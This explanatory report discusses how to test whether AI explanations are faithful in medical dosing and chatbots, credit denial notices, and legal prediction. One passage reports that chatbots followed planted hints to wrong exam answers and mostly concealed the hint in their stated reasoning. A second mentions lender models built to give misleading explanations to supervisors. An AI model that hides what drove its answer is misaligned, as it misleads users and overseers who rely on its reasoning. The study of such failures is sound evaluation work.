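If doctors do better with an explanation, the cause might be its content or just the reassurance of having one. Drug trials deal with the same problem by giving some patients a placebo. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, by He, Ying and colleagues (2026), includes something similar to a placebo.

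Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital cases, and the researchers measured how far each dose was from one agreed by three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose and 0.89 with an explanation added. Only the full drop from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant. The drop from adding the explanation was not, although clinicians' confidence rose from 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10 when they saw it. Accuracy improved mainly among the four junior clinicians.

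For ten cases, the researchers then replaced the real explanation with a false one. They shuffled which features went with which effects, had experts confirm that the result made no medical sense, and didn't tell the clinicians. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for junior clinicians, so the explanation's content made a difference.

It is less clear how much harm the false explanations did, because the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who read a nonsensical explanation and became less sure of the AI would lose points, even though doubt is the right response. Reporting dose errors and confidence separately would show whether the false explanations led to worse doses or only to more caution.

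These explanations were also obviously wrong. An explanation that makes medical sense but doesn't describe the model is more dangerous, and the system's real explanations carry some risk of this. Like LIME, the explainer finds numbers that predict how the model responds to altered cases, but He and colleagues added penalties for numbers that break medical rules. In one case, the patient's blood sugar had risen after an earlier cut in insulin. In the original explanation, this counted as a reason to lower the next dose, but with the penalties added, it counted as a reason to raise it.

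The model stayed the same. If the explainer made a mistake in the original explanation, the change was an improvement. But if the model responded to blood sugar in the wrong direction, the new explanation hides a dangerous fault. Specialists judged 74.3% of the explanations' items fully correct after the changes, up from 52.5%. But they were comparing the items with medical knowledge, so they couldn't tell whether the explainer or the model had been wrong. To find out, the researchers could change the blood sugar values and run the model again.

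*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which biased AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate. It also cites one in which people reading medical images did worse after researchers deliberately put computer-generated marks in the wrong places.

A hospital could build on the insulin study by adding a fourth condition to its own tests, in which doctors see the AI's real answer with an explanation taken from a different patient. Such an explanation would look normal and often make medical sense. If doctors did just as well with it as with the correct explanation, the hospital would know that they weren't using the details in the explanations.

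### Doctors and lay people rating the same answers

A shared standard would be much simpler if one score could serve both clinicians and patients. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on this. The researchers had three chatbots each answer the same 30 medical questions posted on Reddit. Five doctors and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The two groups used different scales, and the table shows some of the averages.

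| Scale | Raters | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | doctors | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | doctors | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | doctors | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness | lay people | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Clear steps to take | lay people | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | lay people | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

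Doctors' ratings of accuracy and lay people's ratings of trust put the chatbots in the same order, although lay people trusted them almost equally. Ratings of ease of understanding reversed that order. A benchmark that averaged all six scales would hide this conflict, which a hospital choosing a chatbot for patients would need to know about.

The ratings of individual answers give little support to Afolabi and colleagues' description of doctors and lay people as generally aligned. The researchers compared each of the five scales used by doctors with each of the three used by lay people, separately for each chatbot. Of these 45 correlations, only eight were statistically significant, and two of the eight were negative. For ChatGPT, the answers that doctors rated as more complete were harder for lay people to understand (−0.38). Lay trust rose with medical accuracy for Gemini (0.47), but hardly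 at all for Claude (0.12) or ChatGPT (0.03). Lay people did not trust any chatbot's answers significantly less when doctors considered them more harmful.

Part of the reason is that people within each group also disagreed. The researchers measured this with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if a second panel of the same size would give the same average ratings and 0 if the ratings are pure noise. It was 0.49 for the doctors and 0.50 for the lay people. A standard formula converts these figures into the reliability of one rater:

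reliability of one rater = R / [k − (k − 1)R]

where R is the reliability of the panel's average and k is the number of raters. This gives about 0.16 for one doctor and 0.09 for one lay person, so a hospital that asked a single doctor to approve a chatbot's answers would learn very little.

Noise also limits how strongly the two panels could have agreed. Even if both had been judging the same quality, the highest correlation to expect would be about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.49. The weak correlations therefore don't prove that doctors and patients want different things. More raters would help, as would asking both groups at least one identical question, since even the same person could answer "is this accurate?" and "do I trust this?" differently.

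The reversed order for ease of understanding is less likely to be noise, because it comes from averages over 30 answers and ten raters. It suggests that one overall score can't serve both groups, even if they could share some parts of a test. A shared benchmark could use the same answers for everyone and report accuracy and understanding separately.

Neither group could judge whether the reasons were faithful. Doctors gave all three chatbots more than 4 out of 5 for logical consistency. In a separate experiment on 100 medical exam questions, the researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the chatbots chose that answer 74–85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasoning, but Claude mentioned it in about half the cases.

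The lay raters weren't patients, either. Their average age was about 25, half were studying for a degree, and none had to act on the advice. People can also rate an explanation as easy to understand without understanding it, so a hospital would still need a comprehension test like the one for the sepsis summary.

### The FDA researchers' framework

Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, propose a framework for evaluating explanations of AI in medical imaging. The framework, which is not FDA policy, is intended to minimize the need for human evaluation. Its four steps test consistency (their word for robustness), plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and usefulness, in that order.

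The results go on a card that also states who the explanation is for, which task it supports, how the developer tested it and when it is known to fail. This would help a hospital because a heatmap that suits a specialist looking for a tumour may not suit anyone else.

To show how the steps work, the researchers tested two kinds of heatmap on 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were artificial, they knew exactly where each lesion was. To test consistency, they lowered the radiation dose and rotated the images, then measured how much the heatmaps changed. The heatmaps varied noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. To test plausibility, they measured how much the brightest area of each heatmap overlapped with the lesion. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the model to see what matters, did much better than Eigen CAM, which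 summarises the model's strongest internal patterns. The example covers the first three steps but not usefulness, the only one that requires a trial with people.

The order of the steps could cause problems if a hospital required explanations to pass each step before moving to the next. A heatmap that never changes would pass the first step but give doctors no useful information. The second step could reject the most valuable explanations. The heatmaps that revealed the COVID-19 models' reliance on letters at the edge of X-rays were faithful but medically implausible, so they would fail on plausibility before anyone tested their fidelity. Testing fidelity first would avoid this, because a faithful but implausible heatmap would then count as evidence against the model instead of the explainer.

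### How seldom clinical studies test faithfulness

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The search found 5,687 unique records, of which 51 qualified. The reviewers excluded 90 of the papers they read in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations, which was the most common reason for exclusion at that stage.

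The type of explanation seemed to matter. Several studies linked explanations that show similar past cases, or name medical concepts as the melanoma systems do, with better decisions and better opinions of the AI. For heatmaps and other feature attributions, studies more often found better opinions, and the effect on decisions was less clear. The melanoma results fit this pattern only loosely, since the 2024 system named medical concepts but produced no clear gain over the AI alone.

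Ud Din and colleagues treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its design, because one person's opinion can sway the result. They admit the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. By this rule, the insulin study, which had eight clinicians, would count as high-risk, while the melanoma and radiology studies would have enough participants.

For each study, the reviewers recorded whether it assessed understanding, trust, effects on decisions, ease of acting on the explanation, and safety, but not whether it assessed faithfulness. This omission is reasonable for a review of clinicians' judgements, but an explanation could do well on all five and still be unfaithful.

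The trials vary in how much they check whether explanations match what the model does. In the 2024 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels that their heatmaps marked as important and measured how far the model's score changed. The insulin study by He and colleagues compared the explainer's overall ranking of features with a separate measure of what the model relied on. The patterns were broadly similar, but this gives little evidence about the explanation for any one patient. Spitzer and colleagues judged whether GPT-4's explanations were medically correct, and they acknowledge that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model.

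Combining the two tests would take little extra work. A hospital could run removal tests on the same explanations that its doctors see in a trial, then compare the doctors' decisions when the explanation passed with their decisions when it failed. If doctors followed wrong advice more often when the explanation was unfaithful, the hospital would have a reason to set a minimum faithfulness score and some evidence for what it should be.

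## Testing explanations of credit and other financial decisions

US law requires lenders to give reasons when they turn down a borrower, so they can't simply drop an explanation, as a hospital can when it doesn't help its doctors. Bank staff and regulators also need to understand the same decision, but for different purposes. The tests in this table are suggestions based on what each person has to do.

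| User | Task | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| denied applicant | find an error in the record, or decide what to change before applying again | give people a credit file with a planted error and a notice, and count how many find the error |
| loan officer | decide whether to follow the model's advice, and tell the customer why | have officers review past applications, some of which the model scored from wrong data |
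| model validator, who checks the bank's models independently | decide whether the method for choosing reasons is sound | rerun the method with other reasonable settings and count how many notices change |
| supervisor | decide whether the bank's notices are accurate | recompute a sample of notices from stored records |

### What US law requires of a notice

A US lender that refuses credit, or makes the terms of an existing account worse, owes the applicant an adverse action notice. The lender must state the specific principal reasons for its decision or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the text of the regulation quoted in America's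 Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, also publishes an official interpretation of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender

- must accurately describe factors that it actually considered or scored;
- may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason;
- must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see its connection with creditworthiness;
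- need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant;
- may choose how many reasons to give, although more than four are unlikely to help.

The first three points require faithfulness, and the third stops a lender from replacing a true reason with a more plausible one. The fourth allows notices that are accurate but hard to use. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" and leave the applicant to work out that it was too short.

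Two CFPB circulars had applied these rules to AI. In 2022, the CFPB confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. In 2023, it told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not specifically and accurately describe the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a Federal Register notice (2025). They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB said that it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The circulars were not binding, and their withdrawal changed neither the regulation nor its official interpretation.

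In April 2026 the CFPB changed the regulation itself. The new rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It removed the "effects test", which could make a lending policy unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) covers the same three areas. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page still lists adverse action notices among the regulation's subjects, and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule kept the duty to send them.

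The rule also kept the ban on deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Notices exist partly to deter this, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. A notice that gave a false but harmless-sounding reason would defeat that purpose.

### How Wells Fargo researchers choose the reasons

The law requires principal reasons but doesn't prescribe a way to find them. For a traditional scorecard this is easy, because every factor earns its own points and the lender can see where the applicant lost most. In a model whose features interact, a factor has no fixed number of points. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a method for such models. They worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, which later filed a patent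 application for the procedure. It has four steps:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Combine closely related features, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors, using Shapley values.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

The researchers prefer log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability of default, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. For our loan model, we can treat the denial score as p. The applicant's 0.80 becomes 1.39 and the all-clear profile's 0.10 becomes −2.20, a difference of 3.58. The high debt ratio (D) contributes 1.81, missed payments (M) 1.40 and short account history (A) 0.38. A notice with two reasons therefore names debt and missed payments.

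The second step can also change the notice. In a demonstration on simulated data, one applicant had an 86% predicted chance of default. When the researchers treated every feature separately, the largest contributions came from the number of accounts in arrears (31% of the difference) and the amount past due (29%). A two-reason notice would have told the applicant about late payments twice. After they combined related features, late payments accounted for 76% and the age of the applicant's credit history for 30%, so the notice would have told the applicant about both. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because other factors counted in the applicant's favour.)

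Combining features can also make a reason too vague. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats credit limit, balance and the share of the limit in use as one factor, because any two of them determine the third. But a lender can't tell from a large contribution by that factor whether to give "balance too high" or "limit too low" as the reason.

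### Which approved applicant to compare with

The loan model approves only three profiles, and each could serve as the reference. The table shows the contributions in log-odds.

| Reference profile | Reference score | D | M | A | Two-reason notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing adverse | 0.10 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 0.38 | debt, missed payments |
| short history only | 0.10 | 1.57 | 2.01 | 0 | missed payments, debt |
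| missed payments only | 0.30 | 1.24 | 0 | 0.99 | debt, short history |

In the last row, missed payments contribute nothing because the approved applicant has them too. All three notices correctly describe the same model and the same borrower, but the third would give the borrower no reason to check whether the missed payments on the record were real.

The CFPB's interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval, or with the average among all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues think a reference close to the cutoff better suits the purpose of a notice. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so it should show where the application fell short of the standard. A comparison with someone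 far above the standard does not show this well.

Nair and colleagues allow such a reference but didn't use one in their demonstration. Their reference profile had a 1.6% predicted chance of default, while the cutoff was 25%. They discuss using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which would show the smallest change needed. They object that the position of the cutoff line is itself an estimate, and that a bank might struggle to explain to customers why each had a different reference.

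In the loan model, the approved profile closest to the cutoff has missed payments, so the argument for a close reference supports the notice that omits them. The problem is that clearing the missed payments would lower the applicant's score from 0.80 to 0.60, more than clearing either of the other features. Averaging over a group of approved applicants, as in the first of the CFPB's examples, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If some of the group have nothing adverse and the rest have missed payments, the second reason on the notice is missed payments until about 51% of the group have them, and short history above that. A lender whose reference group is near such a threshold could give three reasons.

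Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of reference changes the main reason for a credit denial. In each of five runs on simulated credit records, they compared each of 400 declined applicants with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the main reason for 32% of applicants. The model's errors mattered much less. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which was known because the data were simulated, changed the main reason for only about 7%.

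Both groups consist of people who just passed, so either could serve as a reference close to the cutoff. The CFPB also accepts other methods whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its examples. A lender could hardly call the results of two methods substantially similar if they gave a third of applicants different main reasons.

The researchers picked one simulated applicant because the change between comparison groups was especially large. This applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 and use of credit −0.07. When the applicant was compared with the similar group, whose members all had late payments too, late payments contributed only 0.61 and use of credit 1.14.

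When the applicant was compared with the random group, the age of the credit file made the second-largest contribution, at 0.40, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers designed the simulation so that an older file raises the risk for people who use much of their credit, so this isn't a finding about real borrowers. But a lender using such a model could legally write "length of credit history" on the notice, and most readers would assume that their history was too short. A test with applicants should therefore ask them whether each factor counted against them because it was too high or too low.

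### How to share out a joint effect

Choosing a reference still leaves the question of how to rank factors that work together. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote the Wells Fargo ranking as a faithfulness test to show what it rewards. The evaluator resets groups of factors to their reference values and checks whether the score falls further when a group contains more of the factors named in the notice:

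faithfulness of notice N = correlation between s(x) − s(x without G) and |N ∩ G| / k

Here s is the score in log-odds, G is the group of factors that the evaluator resets, and k is the number of reasons in the notice. In general, some groups count more than others, but with three factors all six possible groups count equally. These are the results for the loan, with the all-clear profile as the reference:

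| Notice | Average contribution of its factors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| debt, missed payments | 1.60 | 0.84 |
| debt, short history | 1.09 | 0.32 |
| missed payments, short history | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two columns always rank notices of the same length in the same order. A bank that used this correlation to check the Wells Fargo procedure would therefore always find that it had chosen the best notice, whether or not Shapley values are the right way to choose reasons.

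In one example, the Shapley ranking seems to serve the applicant poorly. A short credit history and high use of credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the figure for use of credit would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

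Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is adverse, and the applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law supports a reference tied to the standard for approval but doesn't settle how to divide joint effects among factors. A lender doesn't have to state how much each reason contributed, so the law doesn't favor a method that divides the score exactly.

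Another test resets all the factors in a notice together, which measures the comprehensiveness of the whole notice. In the first example, resetting late payments and inquiries would lower the score by 5.5, but resetting late payments and use of credit would lower it by 7. In the second, a notice that named both factors would be recognized as removing the penalty. This test suits an applicant who wants to know what to correct, but it can't always identify a single best notice. In the first example, replacing use of credit with short history would give the same result. For the loan, resetting debt along with either missed payments or short history would lead to approval, so the test rules out only the notice that omits debt.

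Lenders can also buy software that produces reasons for credit decisions. Shanklin and colleagues exclude these products because their makers publish less about how they work. They note that FinRegLab, a US research organisation, tested such tools using different criteria. A bank learns little from a tool's score unless it knows which claim the test checked.

### What staff in finance want from an explanation

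The model often doesn't make the decision alone, and this affects what the lender must put in the notice. According to the CFPB, if an application passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score leads to neither approval nor refusal and the officer then refuses the application, the notice must include reasons from both stages. An explainer with access only to the model can't produce either notice correctly, so the lender must also record the officer's reasons.

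In *Identifying XAI User Needs*, Kim, Maathuis and colleagues interviewed five people at each of two companies in the Netherlands to learn what such staff find meaningful. One company lends to businesses, and its system shows the estimated chance of approval with the three most important factors. The other supplies a system that flags possible insurance fraud and shows a risk score with the five most important factors. In both cases, a person makes the final decision.

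Three needs came up repeatedly:

- *A next step.* Interviewees at both companies wanted explanations that helped staff decide what to do. An engineer at the fraud company reported that investigators understood why the model had flagged a claim but not what they should do about it.
- *A coherent story.* Fraud investigators were said to want a scenario that connected the separate factors. Nobody at the lender asked for this, probably because assessing a loan already involves checking factors one by one.
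- *Context.* Interviewees at both companies saw the output as a starting point, to which staff add what they know about the customer.

The researchers also reviewed 73 studies that tested explanations on users. Those studies measured 30 different qualities, but only two concerned how well people performed, and most of the others concerned people's opinions of the explanation or the system. Only one study examined whether people could act on the explanation.

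Ten interviews can identify a need, but they are too few to show how common it is. The interviewees at the fraud company were developers and consultants, so the wish for a coherent story comes from people speaking on behalf of the investigators. A story could also mislead. If the model only added up five warning signs, a story linking them would be more persuasive than a list but less faithful to the model. A company that wants to offer such stories should test whether investigators clear fewer innocent customers after reading them.

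A follow-up, *Designing effective explainable AI* (Maathuis, 2026), compared ways of presenting explanations for decisions on business loans and car insurance claims. The designs covered four types of explanation: important features, counterfactuals, comparisons with similar cases, and rules. Staff who worked with these decisions ranked the designs, and compliance officers, developers and consultants gave their views in a separate workshop.

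The staff preferred short, visual explanations, such as a few decision rules or a chart that placed the customer's risk among similar cases. The other group often wanted more complete and technical versions. This difference fits their jobs, since a compliance officer has to defend the system and a loan officer has to get through the day's applications. But the study was exploratory and had a small sample. It also collected opinions on explanations prepared in advance, so it can't show whether the short versions were faithful or led to better decisions. Neither study tested explanations on denied applicants, who know less than the staff and have more at stake.

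### What validators and supervisors can check

A validator's first task is easier with the Wells Fargo procedure than with explainers that draw random samples, because the procedure always gives the same reasons for the same inputs. The computation is also manageable, since six factors require 64 runs of the model for each reference profile, or 3,200 runs for a group of 50. The validator can then repeat the calculation with other reference groups and ways of combining features, and report the share of applicants whose notice changes.

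The model may also need changes before the reasons given for its decisions make sense. Nair and colleagues argue that predicted risk should never fall because someone has more late payments, and should not jump when a feature barely changes. They built a neural network in which six of the ten features can move predicted risk only in the expected direction. It ranked new borrowers slightly better than an unrestricted network, scoring 0.797 against 0.787 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They were wary of models built from decision trees, because the predictions of such models change in steps. Nair's co-author Sudjianto later used a model of this kind in the simulation with Burakov.

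A validator should also distinguish what moved the score from what provides evidence about the risk of default. If a file records the same late payment twice, the second entry adds no information, even if the model gives weight to both. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, use of credit accounted for 0.42 of the average difference in score, but added only 0.19 to the evidence of default once the rest of the record was known. These figures rest on different comparisons, so the gap doesn't prove that the model was wrong, but it gives the validator a reason to investigate. The applicant's notice must still report what moved the score.

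US supervisors now have fewer means of checking lenders' explanations. When the CFPB withdrew its guidance in 2025, it said it would limit its enforcement to what the law strictly requires, and noted that the states, the Federal Trade Commission and the banking regulators have overlapping powers. According to the CFPB, a May 2026 rule also removed the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. Officials therefore can't use those reports to spot a lender that gives nearly every rejected applicant the same reason.

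Supervisors can still recompute notices from a bank's own records if the bank has kept the model version, the applicant's data, the way it combined features and the reference profile. Because the calculation runs the model on some invented applicants, a model built to produce misleading explanations could also produce misleading results here. Supervisors should therefore check actual decisions too. The reference profile is the easiest of these records to overlook. A supervisor who recomputed our borrower's notice against the all-clear profile would expect it to list missed payments, and might wrongly accuse a lender that had used an applicant closer to the cutoff.

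## Testing explanations with lawyers and courts

Lawyers encounter AI explanations in two situations. In the first, a lawyer or judge uses a tool that predicts how a court will rule, and wants to know the reasons for its prediction. The lawyer has the case file and can judge whether those reasons make legal sense. In the second, a lawyer represents someone harmed by an automated decision, such as a loan rejection, and needs the reasons to contest it. The other side holds the model and the records, and may prefer that nobody finds a mistake.

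### Passages marked by legal experts

Benchmarks for legal prediction tools usually compare the passages an explainer highlights with those that legal experts marked as the correct rationale. The Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC) contains about 35,000 Supreme Court of India cases. For some of them, experts also marked the reasons for the outcome and ranked them by importance (*Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models*, 2023). Only 56 cases have these annotations. A later Indian collection, PredEx, has over 15,000 expert annotations (*Legal Judgment Reimagined*, 2024). *Vichara* (2026), which predicts and explains the outcomes of Indian appeals, still uses the 56 cases, alongside 3,044 from PredEx.

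In 2021, Chalkidis and colleagues published a set of 50 European Court of Human Rights cases in which an expert had marked the relevant paragraphs. Marking whole paragraphs makes the test lenient, because an explainer gets full credit for the right paragraph even if it relied on the wrong words in it.

Some outcomes in these collections are also wrong. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked a 2019 collection by Chalkidis and colleagues that listed 5,263 cases as having no violation of human rights. Only 1,143 of them were listed correctly. In most of the others, the court had ruled the application inadmissible and never decided whether there was a violation. The 2021 collection had only 40 errors among 1,045 such cases. An evaluator should check the outcomes before paying experts to mark the reasons for them.

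### How far the experts agree

One expert's highlights can serve as the correct answer only if another expert would have highlighted much the same text. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, tested this with two specialists in human rights law. Each read the facts of 40 cases, predicted whether the court would find a violation of each article in dispute, and highlighted the words that supported the prediction. The 40 cases yielded 76 case-article pairs.

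They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for identical marks and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the 76 pairs, it averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, and only 13 pairs scored above 0.4.

Suppose one expert marks 485 words in a 2,764-word case and the other marks 373, all three numbers being the averages. A kappa of 0.24 then means that they marked about 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 if both had marked words at random. This calculation ignores the paper's special treatment of common words such as "the".

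The experts disagreed mainly because the task left out legal context. They knew which article the applicant relied on, but not whether it was the main complaint or a secondary one. Article 6, the right to a fair trial, also has several parts, and the experts weren't told which part was at issue. More precise questions would remove only some of this disagreement, because the Convention's wording is deliberately abstract and lawyers can justify the same outcome in different ways.

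A benchmark should therefore use at least two experts and report their agreement next to the explainer's score. These specialists agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.24, so an explainer that reaches 0.24 against one of them agrees with her as well as her colleague did.

The experts should also predict the outcome themselves. In the 2021 European collection, the expert had to mark support for a violation even if she would not have found one herself. Xu and colleagues point out that this can distort the marks when the expert disagrees with the outcome.

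### Faithful reasons that lawyers reject

Even if experts agreed perfectly, their marks would only be a better measure of plausibility. Suppose a model predicts a violation mostly because the facts mention a country that often loses. An accurate explainer would highlight the country's name and score close to zero against the experts' marks. An explainer that highlighted words such as "detained" and "without a lawyer", regardless of what the model relied on, would score much higher.

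Namazov and colleagues measured faithfulness and plausibility separately. They trained a model to predict violations from the text of European cases, then extracted rationales with two methods. To score the rationales, they used versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that take a blank document as the baseline. If p(x) is the model's confidence in its prediction given the full text, p(R) its confidence given only the rationale, p(x without R) its confidence given the rest, and p(blank) its confidence given no text, then, as long as none of the last three exceeds p(x),

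normalised sufficiency = [p(R) − p(blank)] / [p(x) − p(blank)]

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x without R)] / [p(x) − p(blank)]

For example, a model might be 90% confident with the full text, 85% with only the rationale, 60% without the rationale and 50% with a blank document. The rationale would then score 0.88 for sufficiency (0.35 / 0.40) and 0.75 for comprehensiveness (0.30 / 0.40), with higher scores being better on both.

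One legal expert marked the passages supporting a violation in ten cases. A second expert then reviewed three sets of passages for each case, one from the first expert and one from each of the two methods. She judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to establish one. The extracted rationales had strong faithfulness scores but differed substantially from the experts' reasons.

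The test used only ten cases and one judge, and the faithfulness scores are somewhat inflated because both methods select passages by criteria close to what the metrics measure. One method searches for passages that are sufficient and comprehensive, and the other for passages whose removal changes the prediction most. But if the scores are even roughly right, the poor match with legal reasoning comes from a fault in the model rather than the explainer, as it did with the X-ray heatmaps that highlighted letters.

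Highlighted passages may also be the wrong form of explanation for lawyers. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes an earlier survey by Górski and Ramakrishna in which participants saw legal texts with fragments highlighted by LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM. Participants were unsure how to interpret the highlights, because lawyers are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. Tax lawyers in another study also found such explanations unlike anything they worked with.

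A test closer to legal practice would give lawyers predictions that are wrong for a reason they can find in the file, such as a missed deadline for the claim. The evaluator would count how many lawyers notice the problem when they see only the prediction and how many notice it when they also see the explanation.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

When a decision that significantly affects people is based solely on automated processing, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives them the right to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

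On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

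The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation's main purpose is to let people contest the decision, so it must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It also held that the agency must explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her.

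A company can't avoid the duty just by calling its model a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling also binds other national courts that face the same issue, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Testing "the procedure and principles actually applied"

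The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, but the Court did not lay down a test for it. An evaluator with access to the model and the stored records could check each part of an explanation like this:

| Part of the explanation | Check | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| the result it explains | recompute the score from the stored data and model version, and compare it with what the operator received | the results differ |
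| the personal data used | change each item, alone and together with others, and rerun the model | an unnamed item moves the score, or a named one never does |
| how the data were used | work out what the stated principle predicts, and rerun the model to see | the score responds differently |
| what would have changed the result | make the change and rerun the model | the decision stays the same |
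| the role of the score | compare the account with the operator's cutoff and any record of human review | the records show a different procedure |

If the Austrian court is right about the facts, the customer's explanation would fail at the first row, before anyone needed a faithfulness metric.

The loan model shows how the other rows work. Suppose the lender tells our applicant that it gave equal weight to debt, missed payments and short account history. Resetting each factor should then lower the denial score by the same amount. Instead, the score falls by 0.10 for debt, 0.20 for missed payments and 0.05 for short account history, so the explanation fails the third check. If the lender adds that a lower debt ratio would have led to approval, the explanation also fails the fourth check, because the denial score would still be 0.70.

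These checks do not show whether people can understand the explanation. To test that, the evaluator needs to have people with no technical training read it and then say which data the company used and what would have changed the result. The planted-error test suggested for credit notices would work here too. A court-appointed expert can run the checks in the table without revealing the model to the customer, but the test readers must see the same explanation the customer receives.

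The ruling doesn't specify how large a mismatch is acceptable. A small approximation error in a SHAP value might be harmless in an explanation that gives only the main reasons, unless correcting it would change which reasons appear.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which Górski quotes in full, gives people a separate right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

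As of December 2026, this right has little practical effect because it depends on the timetable for high-risk systems. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so it can apply when a person makes the final decision. In that case, as with US credit notices, an explanation of the model alone would be incomplete. Suppose an employer says that software only helped a recruiter choose whom to interview, but the employer's records show that the recruiter followed the software's ranking in 198 of 200 cases. That statement would be misleading even if every reason given for the ranking was faithful.

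The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Lenders and employers may therefore have differently worded duties, but the checks in the table would be useful for both.

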